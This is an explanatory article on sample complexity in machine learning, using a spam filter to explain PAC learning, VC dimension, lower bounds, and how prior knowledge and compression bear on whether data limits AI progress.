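# Sample complexity and data novelty as limits on machine learning: how many examples a system needs to learn a pattern

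## What is sample complexity, and why might it limit AI?

Sample complexity is the number of examples a learner needs before it will reliably get a pattern right. The term belongs to computational learning theory, the branch of computer science that studies what machines can learn and how much data and time they need to learn it. An example is one item that a learner sees, such as a labelled picture, a word of text or a finished game. A learner is any procedure that turns examples into a rule for new cases, from a ten-line program to a large neural network. A learner may need only a few dozen examples for one pattern and more than anyone could collect for another.

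Statisticians had studied the question for years before Valiant recast it for computer science in *A Theory of the Learnable* (1984). Valiant treated learning as acquiring knowledge without explicit programming, and asked what a machine could learn in a feasible number of steps. Servedio (2025), in *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory*, singles out as especially new Valiant's idea that a theory of learning has to count both the data and the computing time.

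Sample complexity matters for AI because current systems learn from so much data. Dwarkesh Patel, in *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026), estimates that leading language models are trained on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. A token is a unit of text that the model reads and predicts, on average somewhat shorter than a word. If learning takes data on that scale, the supply of data might limit how fast AI can improve. Whether it does depends on what "takes" means, which the theory defines precisely.

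### The vocabulary, by way of a spam filter

Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David introduce the subject in *Understanding Machine Learning* (2014) with a spam filter. The user marks incoming messages as spam or not spam. Each marked message is an example, and its mark is the label. The filter has to predict the labels of messages that nobody has marked.

The crudest spam filter memorises every message the user has marked as spam, bins exact repeats and lets everything else through. Its training error, the share of the examples already seen that it gets wrong, is zero. But if spammers never send the same text twice, it catches no new spam. If two in five new messages are spam, its true error, the probability that it mislabels a new message, is therefore 40 percent. The user cares only about the true error, which the learner cannot observe because most of the relevant mail has not arrived. Theorists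 call it overfitting when a rule fits past examples very well but new ones badly.

The idea of "a fresh message" requires an assumption about where messages come from. The standard assumption is that each message is drawn independently from a fixed distribution, which assigns a probability to every possible message. The learner sees only the draws, not the distribution. This assumption is substantial, because a spammer who changes tactics changes the distribution, and any guarantee about the filter no longer holds. Servedio compares this to an animal that has learned which plants are safe to eat on the savannah and then finds itself in a rainforest.

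A better filter generalises. It might keep a list of suspicious words and bin any message that contains at least one of them. Each possible list is a hypothesis, a candidate rule that labels every message, and all the lists together make up the hypothesis class. With 20 words to choose from, there are 2²⁰ (1,048,576) possible lists. Fixing the class in advance limits what the filter can learn. This one can't learn to use arrival times, even if spam tends to arrive at three in the morning. Suppose for now that one of the lists labels all mail correctly. In practice, usually none does, but the learner can still aim to come close to the best available list. This is called agnostic learning.

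Some kinds of message are so rare that a learner would have to see nearly all possible mail before it could label them, so the user tolerates a true error of up to ε (epsilon), say 1 percent. The first 500 messages might also, by chance, all be copies of the same newsletter, and no learner could produce a working filter from those. So the user also tolerates a probability of up to δ (delta), say 5 percent, that an unrepresentative batch of examples will make the filter exceed that error. A learner that meets both demands is probably (δ) approximately (ε) correct, which gives the framework its usual name, PAC learning.

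### The problem, the learner and the computer

With these terms in hand, the definition is short. Hanneke (2015), in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of PAC Learning*, defines sample complexity as the smallest number m for which some learning algorithm, given m random examples, satisfies

P(true error ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − δ

for every possible distribution and for every hypothesis in the class that might be the correct one. The word "some" matters a good deal. The definition takes the best algorithm that could exist, including ones nobody has thought of, so the resulting number describes the problem and the assumptions behind it. It does not describe any particular piece of software.

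Sample efficiency describes how few examples a particular learner uses to reach a given performance. Suppose the spam problem has a sample complexity of 1,000, and one company's filter gets there with 1,200 messages while another's takes 50,000. The second filter is much less sample-efficient, but the problem's sample complexity is still 1,000. People do not always separate the two terms (Servedio, following common usage, applies "sample complexity" to the count for a single algorithm), but the distinction is important in arguments about AI. If a language model reaches some level of skill after ten trillion tokens, we know only that ten trillion were enough for that model with that training method. The skill itself may require fewer.

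The computing power a learner needs is also separate from the number of examples it needs. Two learners may produce equally good filters from the same 1,000 messages, one in a second and the other in a century. Hanneke's definition puts no limit on running time, so it allows algorithms that try every hypothesis in turn. A computer can easily try a million word lists, but 1,000 candidate words give 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible lists, a 302-digit number, and no computer could try them all. In this case, a learner can instead start with all 1,000 words on the list and remove every word that appears in a legitimate message. If some list is correct, the remaining list will fit every example, and finding it takes a single pass through the messages.

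However, in *A General Lower Bound on the Number of Examples Needed for Learning*, Ehrenfeucht, Haussler and colleagues discuss a class for which the best fast algorithm then known needed many more examples than their theory showed to be unavoidable. A learner could therefore save computing time by using more examples.

### Why only a lower bound is a limit

Sample complexity is hard to compute exactly, so theorists look for upper and lower bounds on it. They prove an upper bound by presenting a learner for which a certain number of examples is enough, and a lower bound by showing that no learner could succeed with fewer than a certain number. An upper bound is useful to someone building a filter, but it doesn't establish a limit, because a better learner might need fewer examples. Showing that data must limit a system therefore requires a lower bound.

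A small case shows why learning can require a minimum number of examples. Suppose a learner knows everything about the user's mail except whether "invoice" belongs on the list. Two percent of messages depend on that word, and the user tolerates an error of only 1 percent, so a wrong guess about "invoice" means failure. Until one of those messages arrives, every example fits both the list with "invoice" and the list without it, so the learner has to guess. Any method of guessing will be wrong at least half the time for at least one of the two lists. After 50 messages, there is a 36 percent chance (0.98⁵⁰) that none of them depends on the word, and so at least an 18 percent chance of failure for that list. Getting the failure rate down to 5 percent takes 114 messages. A faster computer or a cleverer algorithm does not help, because the learner has not yet received the information it needs.

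Ehrenfeucht and colleagues proved a general lower bound of this kind, which they note holds even for algorithms with infinite computing resources. The best general upper bound remained somewhat higher for a long time, until Hanneke closed the gap, up to a constant factor, for the case where some hypothesis in the class is exactly right. Agnostic learning has its own matching bounds, and *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning* (2026) recounts their history. So for problems that fit the framework, theorists know roughly the minimum number of examples needed.

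This minimum holds only under the stated conditions, though, and it can fall sharply when they change. The learner in the invoice case had to wait for random mail. If it could ask the user questions, like the "active" learner Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David describe, it could write a message containing the word "invoice", ask for the label, and finish with one example where the passive learner needed 114. A learner that already knew how this user treats invoices would need no examples. The general theorems also cover the worst possible distribution, and real mail may be much easier to learn from.

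### The argument that data limit progress

The same terms apply to modern AI with small changes. For a language model, the input is the text so far instead of a message, and the label is the next token. A graded penalty, called the loss, replaces the count of mistakes. The hypothesis class is the set of all predictors the network could become. The argument that there is a limit to how fast such a system can learn has four steps.

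1. **Data must rule out the rival patterns.** Before any mail arrives, the 20-word filter has 1,048,576 lists to choose from. One legitimate message containing "invoice" and "meeting" eliminates every list with either word on it and leaves 262,144. Thinking harder about that message will not thin them out any further.
2. **Only data that is new to the learner does so.** A second legitimate message with the same two words eliminates nothing. What counts is data novelty: how much an example reduces the learner's uncertainty, given what it has already seen. A million copies of a newsletter are a large file and a single piece of evidence.
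3. **Finding the surviving pattern takes computation.** The examples may single out one hypothesis long before any algorithm has located it, and for some classes nobody knows a quick way to search.
4. **So progress cannot outrun the supply of new data and the speed of algorithms.** If AI improves by learning patterns it did not have before, each improvement costs fresh evidence and computing steps, and neither is available without limit.

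Versions of this argument appear in the pseudonymous 2023 essay *Inference Speed is Not Unbounded*, in Patel's essay, and in Tom Reed's *The Goodhart Singularity* (2026). Reed uses it to argue against the idea that AI systems could rapidly improve themselves. Tom Davidson disputes the conclusion in Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026). Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, a journalist's account of both camps, reports that they disagree much more about when rapid progress will come than about whether it will.

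Every learner needs evidence that discriminates between hypotheses, and searching through them takes work. Since this is true even of systems that learn extremely fast, it implies nothing about pace without specific quantities. Suppose a system now uses ten trillion tokens to acquire some skill. If the minimum for that skill is five trillion, better algorithms can at most halve the data needed, and the argument that sample complexity limits AI is strong, unless the minimum itself can be lowered by prior knowledge that narrows the hypothesis class or by letting the system request the most informative examples. If the minimum is a hundred million, there is room for a 100,000-fold improvement before the limit binds, and today's training sets are enormous because of today's methods. We can't use the theorems to tell which case holds until somebody specifies the hypothesis class, the distribution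 and the tolerated error, which is easy for word lists and very hard for a skill like running a company or designing an experiment.

The minimum number of examples doesn't set a speed limit by itself, because the time needed to collect them depends on how quickly they arrive. The 114 messages needed to settle the invoice question would take a little over a day to arrive at a hundred messages a day, but more than two years at one a week.

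## How many examples are enough, and how many are unavoidable?

In the 20-word spam filter, suppose again that one of the 1,048,576 possible lists labels all mail correctly, and let the learner return any list that fits every message so far. This fails only if a bad list, one with a true error above ε, has also fitted every message by luck. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David bound the probability of this as follows.

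1. A bad list labels a random message correctly with probability below 1 − ε. It therefore fits m independent messages with probability below (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is at most e^(−εm).
2. The class contains at most |H| bad lists, where |H| is the number of hypotheses. The probability that at least one of them fits all m messages can't exceed the sum of their separate probabilities, so it is at most |H|e^(−εm).
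3. The user accepts a failure probability of δ, so |H|e^(−εm) must be no larger than δ.

Solving for m gives

m ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε

where ln is the natural logarithm. With |H| = 2²⁰, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, this comes to (13.86 + 3.00)/0.01, or 1,686 messages. By then, a list that errs on 1 percent of mail has about one chance in 23 million of having survived, which is small enough to cover a million such lists at once.

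The size of the class has little effect because the number of messages needed grows only with its logarithm. Doubling the number of lists adds 69 messages. With 1,000 candidate words, the number of lists has 302 digits, yet 69,615 messages are enough. Raising the confidence also has little effect, since cutting δ from 5 percent to 0.05 percent adds 461 messages. Accuracy matters more, because halving ε doubles the total number of messages.

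Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David consider a much larger class, which contains every classifier that can be written as a C++ program of up to a billion bits (125 megabytes). If one of those programs is exactly right, about 69 billion examples are enough to find one that errs at most 1 percent of the time, provided the learner can search through all the programs, which no computer could do. The derivation also spreads the permitted risk evenly over the hypotheses, and a learner with good reason to favour some of them can learn from fewer examples.

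### When no pattern is perfect

*Algorithms and Uncertainty* (Karlin, 2017) gives two reasons why there may be no perfect list. The correct rule may lie outside the class, or the features may not determine the label. For example, a patient's blood pressure and temperature may not be enough to tell whether they have a disease. In the spam case, the user might delete one message and keep another that contains exactly the same words.

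When even the best list makes mistakes, a single mistake no longer rules a list out. The learner has to estimate each list's error rate from the examples and pick the list with the lowest estimate. If every list's training error is within ε/2 of its true error, the chosen list's true error is at most ε above that of the best list, because training error can be up to ε/2 too low for the chosen list and up to ε/2 too high for the best one.

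How many messages make all the estimates that good? Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, puts the probability that one list's training error strays from its true error by more than t at no more than 2e^(−2mt²). Setting t = ε/2 and adding up over all the lists, as before, gives

m ≥ 2 ln(2|H|/δ) / ε²

For the same class, accuracy and confidence, the answer is now about 351,000 messages, 208 times as many.

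Most of that jump comes from replacing 1/ε with 1/ε². When a perfect list exists, the learner only has to wait for each bad list to make one mistake, and a list that errs 1 percent of the time makes about one every hundred messages. Without a perfect list, the learner may have to distinguish a list with a 10 percent error rate from one with 11 percent. In 1,686 messages they would make about 169 and 185 mistakes, but each count typically strays from its expected value by 12 or 13, so the worse list can easily make fewer mistakes. Random variation in an error rate shrinks only with the square root of the number of examples, so halving the gap that a learner can detect takes four times the data. After 351,000 messages, the expected gap between the two lists is about 3,500 mistakes, and the typical variation in each count is under 200.

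Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David apply the same formula to any classifier with p adjustable numbers, each stored in 64 bits. At most 2⁶⁴ᵖ such classifiers exist, and (128p + 2 ln(2/δ))/ε² examples are enough. For a neural network with a billion adjustable numbers, small by current standards, that is about 1.3 quadrillion examples at ε = 0.01. Patel estimated tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens for leading language models. The comparison is loose, because predicting the next token isn't a yes-or-no question and neighbouring tokens aren't independent. Still, it is a reason not to assume that a system needs as many examples as the formula gives.

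### Counting what a class can do

Part of the excess arises because the formula counts hypotheses separately even when they behave almost alike. For example, a spam filter might reject any message whose share of capital letters exceeds a threshold. The threshold can be any real number, so |H| is infinite and the formula gives no finite answer, although the problem is easy. If some threshold separates spam from legitimate mail perfectly, the learner can choose any value between the highest share of capitals among the legitimate training messages and the lowest among the spam. Its error can exceed ε only if no training message falls in at least one of two bands, which lie on either side of the true threshold and each hold a share ε of all mail. The probability of this is at most 2(1 − ε)ᵐ, so ln(2/δ)/ε messages suffice, which is 369 for the usual ε and δ.

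Vapnik and Chervonenkis found the right way to measure such a class around 1970. A class shatters a set of points if, for every possible labelling of those points, it contains a hypothesis that produces that labelling. The VC dimension of the class, written d, is the size of the largest set it can shatter.

A threshold of 20 percent bins a message with 30 percent capitals and a threshold of 40 percent lets it through, so the class shatters this one point. No threshold bins that message but passes one with 60 percent capitals. The same is true of any two messages, so d = 1. A filter that bins messages whose share of capitals lies within some range has d = 2, because with three messages it can never bin the outer two and pass the middle one. For the 20-word filter, consider 20 messages that each contain a different one of the words and none of the others. Each of the 2²⁰ possible labellings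 has a list that produces it, so d = 20. A class of this size can't have a larger d, because shattering d points takes at least 2ᵈ hypotheses.

In these examples d equals the number of quantities the learner has to set, which is common but not always true. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David describe a class of sine waves that has only one adjustable number, the frequency, but an infinite VC dimension. A learner can make the wave fit any labelling of suitably chosen points by raising the frequency.

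Shattering matters because when a class can fit any labels, the learner learns nothing from fitting them. If the class shatters 2m points and the learner has seen m of them, the class still allows every labelling of the other m. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David write, "If someone can explain every phenomenon, his explanations are worthless." Beyond d points, the class can no longer produce every labelling, and the fraction it can produce shrinks quickly. By Sauer's lemma, a class with d = 20 can label 1,000 messages in fewer than 10⁴³ of about 10³⁰¹ conceivable ways. Most labellings would contradict every hypothesis in the class, so finding a hypothesis that fits the data is evidence for it.

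### Bounds that meet

In 1989 Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues connected the VC dimension to the framework that Valiant had proposed five years earlier. A class is learnable in Valiant's sense, with a finite number of examples that works for every distribution, exactly when d is finite. They also showed that any learner that returns a hypothesis consistent with the data succeeds with a number of examples of order

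(d ln(1/ε) + ln(1/δ)) / ε

In the same year Ehrenfeucht and colleagues supplied a lower bound that grows as d/ε. Together with another from Blumer and colleagues, it shows that no learner can do better than order

(d + ln(1/δ)) / ε

The two expressions differ by a factor of ln(1/ε), which is 4.6 when ε is 1 percent and 13.8 when it is one in a million. The gap stayed open for more than 25 years. Closing it was difficult partly because the simplest learners, which must answer with a member of the class, can't avoid the extra factor in general, as *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning* reports.

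Hanneke removed it by building on a breakthrough by Hans Simon. The algorithm forms many overlapping subsets of the examples, finds a consistent hypothesis for each, and takes a majority vote. The resulting classifier need not belong to the hypothesis class, as *Proper Learning, Helly Number, and an Optimal SVM Bound* (2020) also notes. For example, suppose three lists each contain one word, "invoice", "prize" or "urgent", and each list bins any message containing its word. Their majority vote bins a message only if it contains at least two of those words, and no single list can apply that rule. Hanneke's algorithm was too slow for most practical use, but Larsen proved in *Bagging is an Optimal PAC Learner* (2022) that bagging, which runs one learner on many random resamples of the data and takes a vote of the results, reaches the same optimum. Bagging dates from 1996 and is a standard topic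 in undergraduate courses.

When the class contains a perfect hypothesis, a well-known classification method comes within a constant factor of the worst-case minimum number of examples. When no hypothesis is perfect, that minimum is of order (d + ln(1/δ))/ε², and choosing the hypothesis with the fewest mistakes on the training examples attains it.

### Where the lower bounds come from

The simplest way to prove a lower bound is to count bits. A yes-or-no label has two possible values, so m labels have at most 2ᵐ possible combinations, and a learner that sees only those labels can give at most 2ᵐ different answers. It therefore needs at least log₂|H| labels to single out one of |H| patterns. The 20-word filter has 2²⁰ possible lists, so the learner needs at least 20 labels. If all the lists were equally likely at the start, a learner with 15 labels would name the right one at most one time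 in 32, however well it reasoned.

A learner could reach this minimum of 20 by writing its own one-word messages and asking for their labels. Labels on random mail are much less informative, since the learner can predict most of them in advance. The bit count also assumes that the learner must find the exact pattern. By that count, the capital-letters filter would need infinitely many labels, although 369 messages are enough for an error of 1 percent.

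Noise also raises the number of examples needed, as coin flips show. Suppose a coin is either fair or lands heads with probability ½ + γ, where γ is 0.01. In 100 flips, the fair coin gives 50 heads on average and the biased one 51, but the count typically varies by 5. In 10,000 flips, the averages are 5,000 and 5,100 and the typical variation is 50, so the bias stands out. Over m flips, the gap between the averages grows as γm and the variation as √m/2, so telling the coins apart takes on the order of 1/γ² flips. This is consistent with the bit count, because a label that agrees with the truth only 51 percent of the time carries about 0.0003 bits, and it takes about 3,500 such labels to supply one bit.

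Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David turn this into a lower bound on learning. Suppose the same message keeps arriving in a mailbox, and the user deletes it slightly more or slightly less than half the time. The probabilities of the two labels differ by ε, so a filter that predicts the less common one has an error rate ε higher than necessary. Any learner needs at least ln(1/(4δ))/(2ε²) examples to choose reliably, or about 8,000 when ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05. For a class with VC dimension d, they use d such messages, each with its own probability of being deleted. The examples are divided among the d messages, which is why d multiplies 1/ε² in the bound.

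For the 20-word filter at ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the bounds come out as follows.

| | Enough for some learner | Too few for any learner |
|---|---|---|
| One list is perfect | 1,686 | below about 297 |
| No list need be perfect | about 351,000 | below about 8,000 |

The 297 comes from Blumer and colleagues' bound, ((1 − ε)/ε) ln(1/δ). The reasoning is the same as in the "invoice" example, but the undecided word is even rarer. The theorems determine how the number of examples needed grows, but even in this toy problem they leave the number itself uncertain by a factor of about 6 in one case and more than 40 in the other.

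### What "worst case" hides

All these figures hold for the worst possible distribution. Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Universal Learning*, object that the worst distribution can change with the number of examples. For a learner with 100 messages, the hardest mailbox might be one whose decisive word appears in 1 percent of mail. With 10,000 messages, that word is no longer a problem, and the hardest mailbox might be one whose decisive word appears in 0.01 percent. The worst-case curve therefore combines errors from different mailboxes, and the error in any one of them may fall much faster.

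Suppose every incorrect list is wrong on at least 2 percent of one user's messages. The reasoning at the start of this section then puts the probability that any incorrect list still fits the data below 0.2 percent after 1,000 messages and below one in 300 billion after 2,000. For 2,000 messages, the worst-case formula gives only 95 percent confidence that the error is at most 0.84 percent.

Bousquet and colleagues study how fast a learner's error can fall on any fixed data distribution as the number of examples, n, grows. They call this a universal rate and prove that, apart from trivial classes, only three exist.

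- **Exponential.** The error falls like e^(−n). Every finite class belongs here, including the word lists. So does the capital-letters filter if its threshold has to be a whole number of capitals.
- **Linear.** The error falls like 1/n. This is the best possible rate when the threshold can be any real number, because for any learner there is some fixed distribution on which the error falls no faster.
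- **Arbitrarily slow.** Some learner's error still goes to zero on every distribution, but nobody can promise a schedule. However slow a rate one names, some distribution makes the learner slower. The class of all possible patterns is an example.

A class with infinite VC dimension can still have a fast universal rate. Bousquet and colleagues describe a domain made up of separate groups of items, one group of each size, and a class in which each pattern marks some of the items in a single group. This class shatters sets of every size, so its VC dimension is infinite and it is not learnable by Valiant's standard. But one marked item identifies the group, which leaves only finitely many possible patterns, so the universal rate is exponential.

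Real learning may still need a lot of data. The constants in a universal rate depend on the distribution, and the fast decline may start very late. If some wrong list errs on only one message in a million, the calculation above gives no useful guarantee until about 14 million messages have arrived. For some classes, the worst-case rate is also the true rate on a single fixed distribution. A learner that simply fits the data can also be arbitrarily slow on a class where a better-designed one would be exponentially fast. The theorems that Bousquet and colleagues proved in 2020 cover only the case where the class contains hypotheses with errors as close to zero as one likes. Still, their work means that quoting d/ε isn't enough to show that a particular AI system must be short of data. One has to show that the data the system actually receives are hard to learn from.

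### When nobody can compute the number

Anyone who knows d, ε and δ can calculate how many examples are enough to train a spam filter, but in a model of learning to produce text, calculating a sufficient number can be impossible.

In 2024, Kleinberg and Mullainathan introduced a model called language generation in the limit. A language here is a set of strings, such as all valid arithmetic expressions. An opponent picks one language from a known collection and reveals its strings in any order. The learner must reach a point after which every string it produces is new and belongs to the language. Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that, for any collection whose languages can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, some learner always reaches this point. They did not quantify how long it takes.

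Arenas, Barceló and colleagues (2025), in *Language Generation in the Limit*, studied how many examples a learner needs when the collection of languages is finite. The number depends on how much the languages overlap. Suppose two languages share exactly 1,000 strings. If the opponent shows those 1,000 first, any new string the learner produces is wrong for at least one of the languages. The next new string the opponent shows must belong to only one language, which reveals the target. So 1,001 is the smallest number of different examples that guarantees the learner can answer correctly.

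No program can compute the size of the overlap for every pair of context-free languages, which are languages whose grammars allow nesting, like brackets within brackets. Arenas and colleagues start from Turing's result that no program can decide, for every computer program, whether it will ever stop. Given any program, they construct two grammars whose languages share exactly 2ᵗ strings if the program stops after t steps. If some method could compute a sufficient number of examples, m, for every pair of grammars, the overlap would have to be smaller than m, so a program that ever stops would do so within log₂m steps. Running the program for that many steps would then show whether it ever stops, which would contradict Turing's result.

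Butoi and Cotterell (2026), in *On the Sample Complexity of Language Generation in the Limit*, extended the result to more realistic conditions. The number of examples needed remains uncomputable if a limited number of the examples are false, if the learner has to continue a given prompt, or if it may ask a limited number of questions about whether a string belongs to the language. They assume that the target is in the collection, the collection is finite, each language in it is infinite, every string is definitely in or out of a language, and the answers to questions are truthful. The limit on questions matters because, with two languages, one question about a string that belongs to only one of them would identify the target, and the learner would need no examples.

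Simpler languages have computable bounds, but these can be enormous. For two languages over a two-letter alphabet, each recognised by a machine with 10 internal states, the general guarantee is 2¹⁰⁰ examples, a 31-digit number. Butoi and Cotterell show that if the machines can never return to a state they have left, 524,288 examples are enough, and that for some pairs 184,755 are too few.

The uncomputability result is less damaging to language models than it sounds. A sufficient number of examples always exists, and a person could work it out for many particular pairs of grammars, but no single method works for every pair. The number also depends on when the learner makes its last mistake, which can be very late even if mistakes are rare. Butoi and Cotterell cite a 2026 result by Kleinberg and others that for any finite collection of languages, some learner makes at most log₂ of the collection's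 size in mistakes, which is one mistake for two languages. Butoi and Cotterell accept that a model trained on real text may not satisfy their assumptions, which they think are better suited to tasks such as producing output that has to match one of a few fixed formats.

The model is severe because the examples can arrive in a hostile order and the learner must eventually be perfect. *PAC Learning to Sample* (Kalavasis, Li and Zampetakis, 2026) drops both conditions. Its learner sees random valid strings of a fixed length, such as working Python programs, and has to generate strings whose distribution is within ε of the true one. With unlimited computing time, the number of examples it needs scales with the VC dimension, as it does for a spam filter.

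## How much can prior knowledge replace examples?

A message can contain any combination of the filter's 20 words, so there are 1,048,576 kinds of message. If a rule could label each kind independently, there would be 2^1,048,576 possible rules. The word lists are a tiny fraction of these. A learner that considers only word lists is using prior knowledge, and without something like it the learner couldn't generalise at all.

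Suppose a learner classifies messages as spam or legitimate using only which of the words "invoice", "prize" and "urgent" they contain, so there are eight kinds of message. If it has seen labelled messages of five kinds, eight patterns fit those labels, one for each way of labelling the three unseen kinds. For any one unseen kind, four patterns make it spam and four make it legitimate, so any prediction is right under exactly half of them. A coin flip does as well, and so does a learner that always predicts the opposite of what the data suggest.

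As Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues recount in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023), Wolpert and Schaffer proved in the 1990s that every learner gets an average of 50 percent of unseen cases right across all possible yes-or-no patterns. To do better, a learner needs an inductive bias, which is whatever makes it prefer some patterns to others before it sees the data. According to *Deep Learning in Astrophysics* (2025), Tom Mitchell formalised the idea in 1980 and proved that a learner without such a bias can't outperform memorisation.

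*No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) disputes some people's reading of the no-free-lunch theorem as proof that no general-purpose learner can exist. It objects that counting all patterns equally already assumes that the labels a learner has seen carry no information about the rest. Nearly all of those patterns also have no pattern in the everyday sense. Fewer than one in a million has a description at least 21 bits shorter than the plain list of its labels.

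With real data, by contrast, Goldblum and colleagues used neural networks to compress the labels of image collections and data tables to well below the length of the plain list. They also rearranged tables, such as those on airline delays, into images, and networks designed for photographs still generalised on them. Untrained language models with random weights favoured simple sequences. So the weak assumption that the pattern has a short description seems to work for many kinds of data. The evidence comes from data people have collected, and a new task could still violate the assumption.

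### What one bit is worth

Instead of dividing the permitted failure probability δ equally among the hypotheses, a learner with reason to favour some of them can divide it unequally. Before seeing any examples, it gives each hypothesis h a weight P(h), with all the weights adding up to at most 1, and allots h a share δP(h) of the permitted risk. As before, a hypothesis with a true error above ε fits m random examples with probability at most e^(−εm). Setting this no higher than δP(h) and solving for m gives

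m ≥ (ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / ε

With this many examples, a learner that returns h, having found that it fits them all, can rely on an error of at most ε. The shares of risk add up to no more than δ, so the guarantee fails with probability at most δ, whichever hypothesis the learner returns. Langford (2005), in *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification*, calls this the Occam's razor bound, because one natural way to set the weights is to fix a code and give a pattern that takes b bits to describe a weight of 2⁻ᵇ. Shorter descriptions then need fewer examples. (Solomonoff induction extends such weights to every possible program.)

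At ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, a pattern that takes 50 bits to describe needs about 3,765 examples. If earlier learning has cut the description to 5 bits, about 646 are enough. Each bit adds about 69 examples. At zero bits the formula still gives 300, the number needed to check a single filter chosen in advance. A user who trusted the prior knowledge completely could skip this check, but the bound applies without assuming that the knowledge is right.

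Earlier learning can shorten a pattern's description. Suppose an email company has trained filters for many users and found that 16 lists suit most of them. It can give each of those lists a 5-bit code, which uses half the total weight, and leave the other half for all the remaining patterns. A user with one of the 16 popular lists now needs 646 messages instead of 3,765. For a user with an unusual list, the description grows from 50 bits to 51, and the filter needs 3,835 messages, 70 more than before. Preferring the popular lists therefore adds few examples when the preference is wrong, whereas a company that allowed only those lists could never learn the unusual one.

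The company doesn't have to be right about a new user, but it has to fix its weights before it sees the user's mail. Otherwise it could give a weight of 1 to whichever list happened to fit. McAllester (2003), in *PAC-Bayesian Stochastic Model Selection*, stresses that the guarantee holds with no assumed relation between the weights and the data, but becomes weak if every favoured pattern fits poorly. For the same reason, a short description is no evidence that a rule is true. *"Occam"-style Bounds for Long Programs* objects that Occam's razor is about truth, while these theorems are about predictive accuracy.

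Langford also proved that nobody can improve the bound much in general without more information about the problem. For any choice of weights, he constructed a learning problem on which the bound is nearly exact. When no pattern is perfect, ε² replaces ε here too. Keeping a pattern's true error within 1 percentage point of its training error takes about 188,000 examples for a 50-bit description and 32,000 for a 5-bit one.

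### Why counting parameters misleads

The figure of 1.3 quadrillion examples came from treating every setting of a billion parameters, or adjustable numbers, as equally plausible. A 2017 experiment by Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues, described in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025), showed a problem with this kind of reasoning. They trained convolutional networks, which are designed for images, on images with random labels. The networks fitted these labels, from which nobody could learn anything about new images. Yet networks of the same kind generalised well on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, when trained with the real labels.

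If a class of models can fit random labels on the whole training set, it is too rich for its VC dimension to give a useful guarantee. The number of parameters and the VC dimension are also the same whether the labels are real or random, so neither can explain why a network generalises with real labels but not with random ones. Zhang and colleagues concluded that understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalisation, and maintained this in a 2021 follow-up.

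Wilson disagrees, arguing that the Occam bound and related bounds had covered such cases for decades. In Wilson's account, neural networks have a soft inductive bias, meaning they can represent almost any pattern, but training tends to find simple ones when simple ones fit. Wilson reproduces the effect with three polynomials. One has order 2, meaning its highest allowed power of x is 2, and the other two have order 15. One of the order-15 polynomials is also penalized for each term, more heavily for higher powers. It can represent a very complicated curve, but it produces a straight line if the data lie on one. Over repeated fits to data from three functions of differing complexity, the penalized polynomial did as well as or better than the other two at every training set size.

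To apply the bound to a network, a researcher trains the network, compresses it, and uses the size of the compressed file as the description length. Wilson cites a network with millions of parameters for which this method guarantees, with 95 percent confidence, an error of at most 16.6 percent on CIFAR-10. After training, larger networks often compress to smaller files than small networks do. This may be partly because extra parameters increase the number of parameter settings that give the same simple solution, which makes simple solutions easier to find, but Wilson considers the full reason an open question.

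Guarantees were harder to obtain for language models, because neighbouring tokens depend on each other. Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, avoided the problem by treating each document as one example. They trained models of up to about 800 million parameters in a highly compressible form, and obtained the first guarantees that language models would do better than random guessing. Larger models had better guarantees, but the compression was so severe that the models wrote ungrammatical text.

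Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, found a way to count tokens instead of documents. Because tokens are far more numerous, the file storing the model could be much larger, which let them cover LLaMA2-70B, a 70-billion-parameter model in practical use. They stored each parameter in as few as two bits. At two bits each, the file has about 140 billion bits, and their dataset has 1.2 trillion tokens, or nearly nine for each bit.

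This guarantee covers new continuations of passages in the training data, but not new passages. "Better than random guessing" is also a low standard for a model that writes fluent text. Because the size of the compressed file is known only after training, such bounds can't be used to predict how much data a model will need. They do show that the number of parameters is the wrong quantity to use.

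Compression also suggests that prior knowledge can replace examples of structured patterns more easily than it can replace arbitrary facts. As Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues shrank a model, it lost memorised facts faster than the ability to recognise structured patterns. A good prior can further shorten the already short description of a pattern, but an arbitrary fact, such as a telephone number, has no short description and has to be supplied.

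### Sharing the cost among tasks

Prior knowledge can come from a designer, from evolution or from other tasks. Suppose every user's spam filter takes 50 bits to describe, of which 45 are the same for everyone (how to recognise a misspelt word, say) and 5 are personal. By the Occam bound, a learner that treats each user separately needs 3,765 messages per user to reach an error of 1 percent. A learner that trains on n users at once has to determine 45 + 5n bits from all n users' mail. To reach an average error of 1 percent across the users, it needs about 688 messages per user with 10 users and 381 with 100.

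Jonathan Baxter developed the general theory in *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning* (2000). When n tasks share a representation (a common way of describing the inputs), the number of examples needed per task scales as a + b/n, where a is the number needed to learn what is specific to each task and b is the number needed to learn the representation. The b examples are spread across the tasks, and a later task needs only enough examples to learn its own part. This works if the later task comes from the same source as the earlier ones and the learner has seen enough tasks to know what they have in common. For example, a representation learned from three very similar users may not suit other users.

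*Exploring Line Bundle Standard Models with Transformers* (2026) uses a neural network to search for string theory configurations that could reproduce known particle physics. In one case, networks that started from scratch needed 1,185,109 attempts on average to find a first solution, while networks already trained on a related version of the problem needed 207,530. The second figure is an average over three runs, in which the reduction ranged from 70 to 94 percent, and it excludes the attempts spent on the earlier version.

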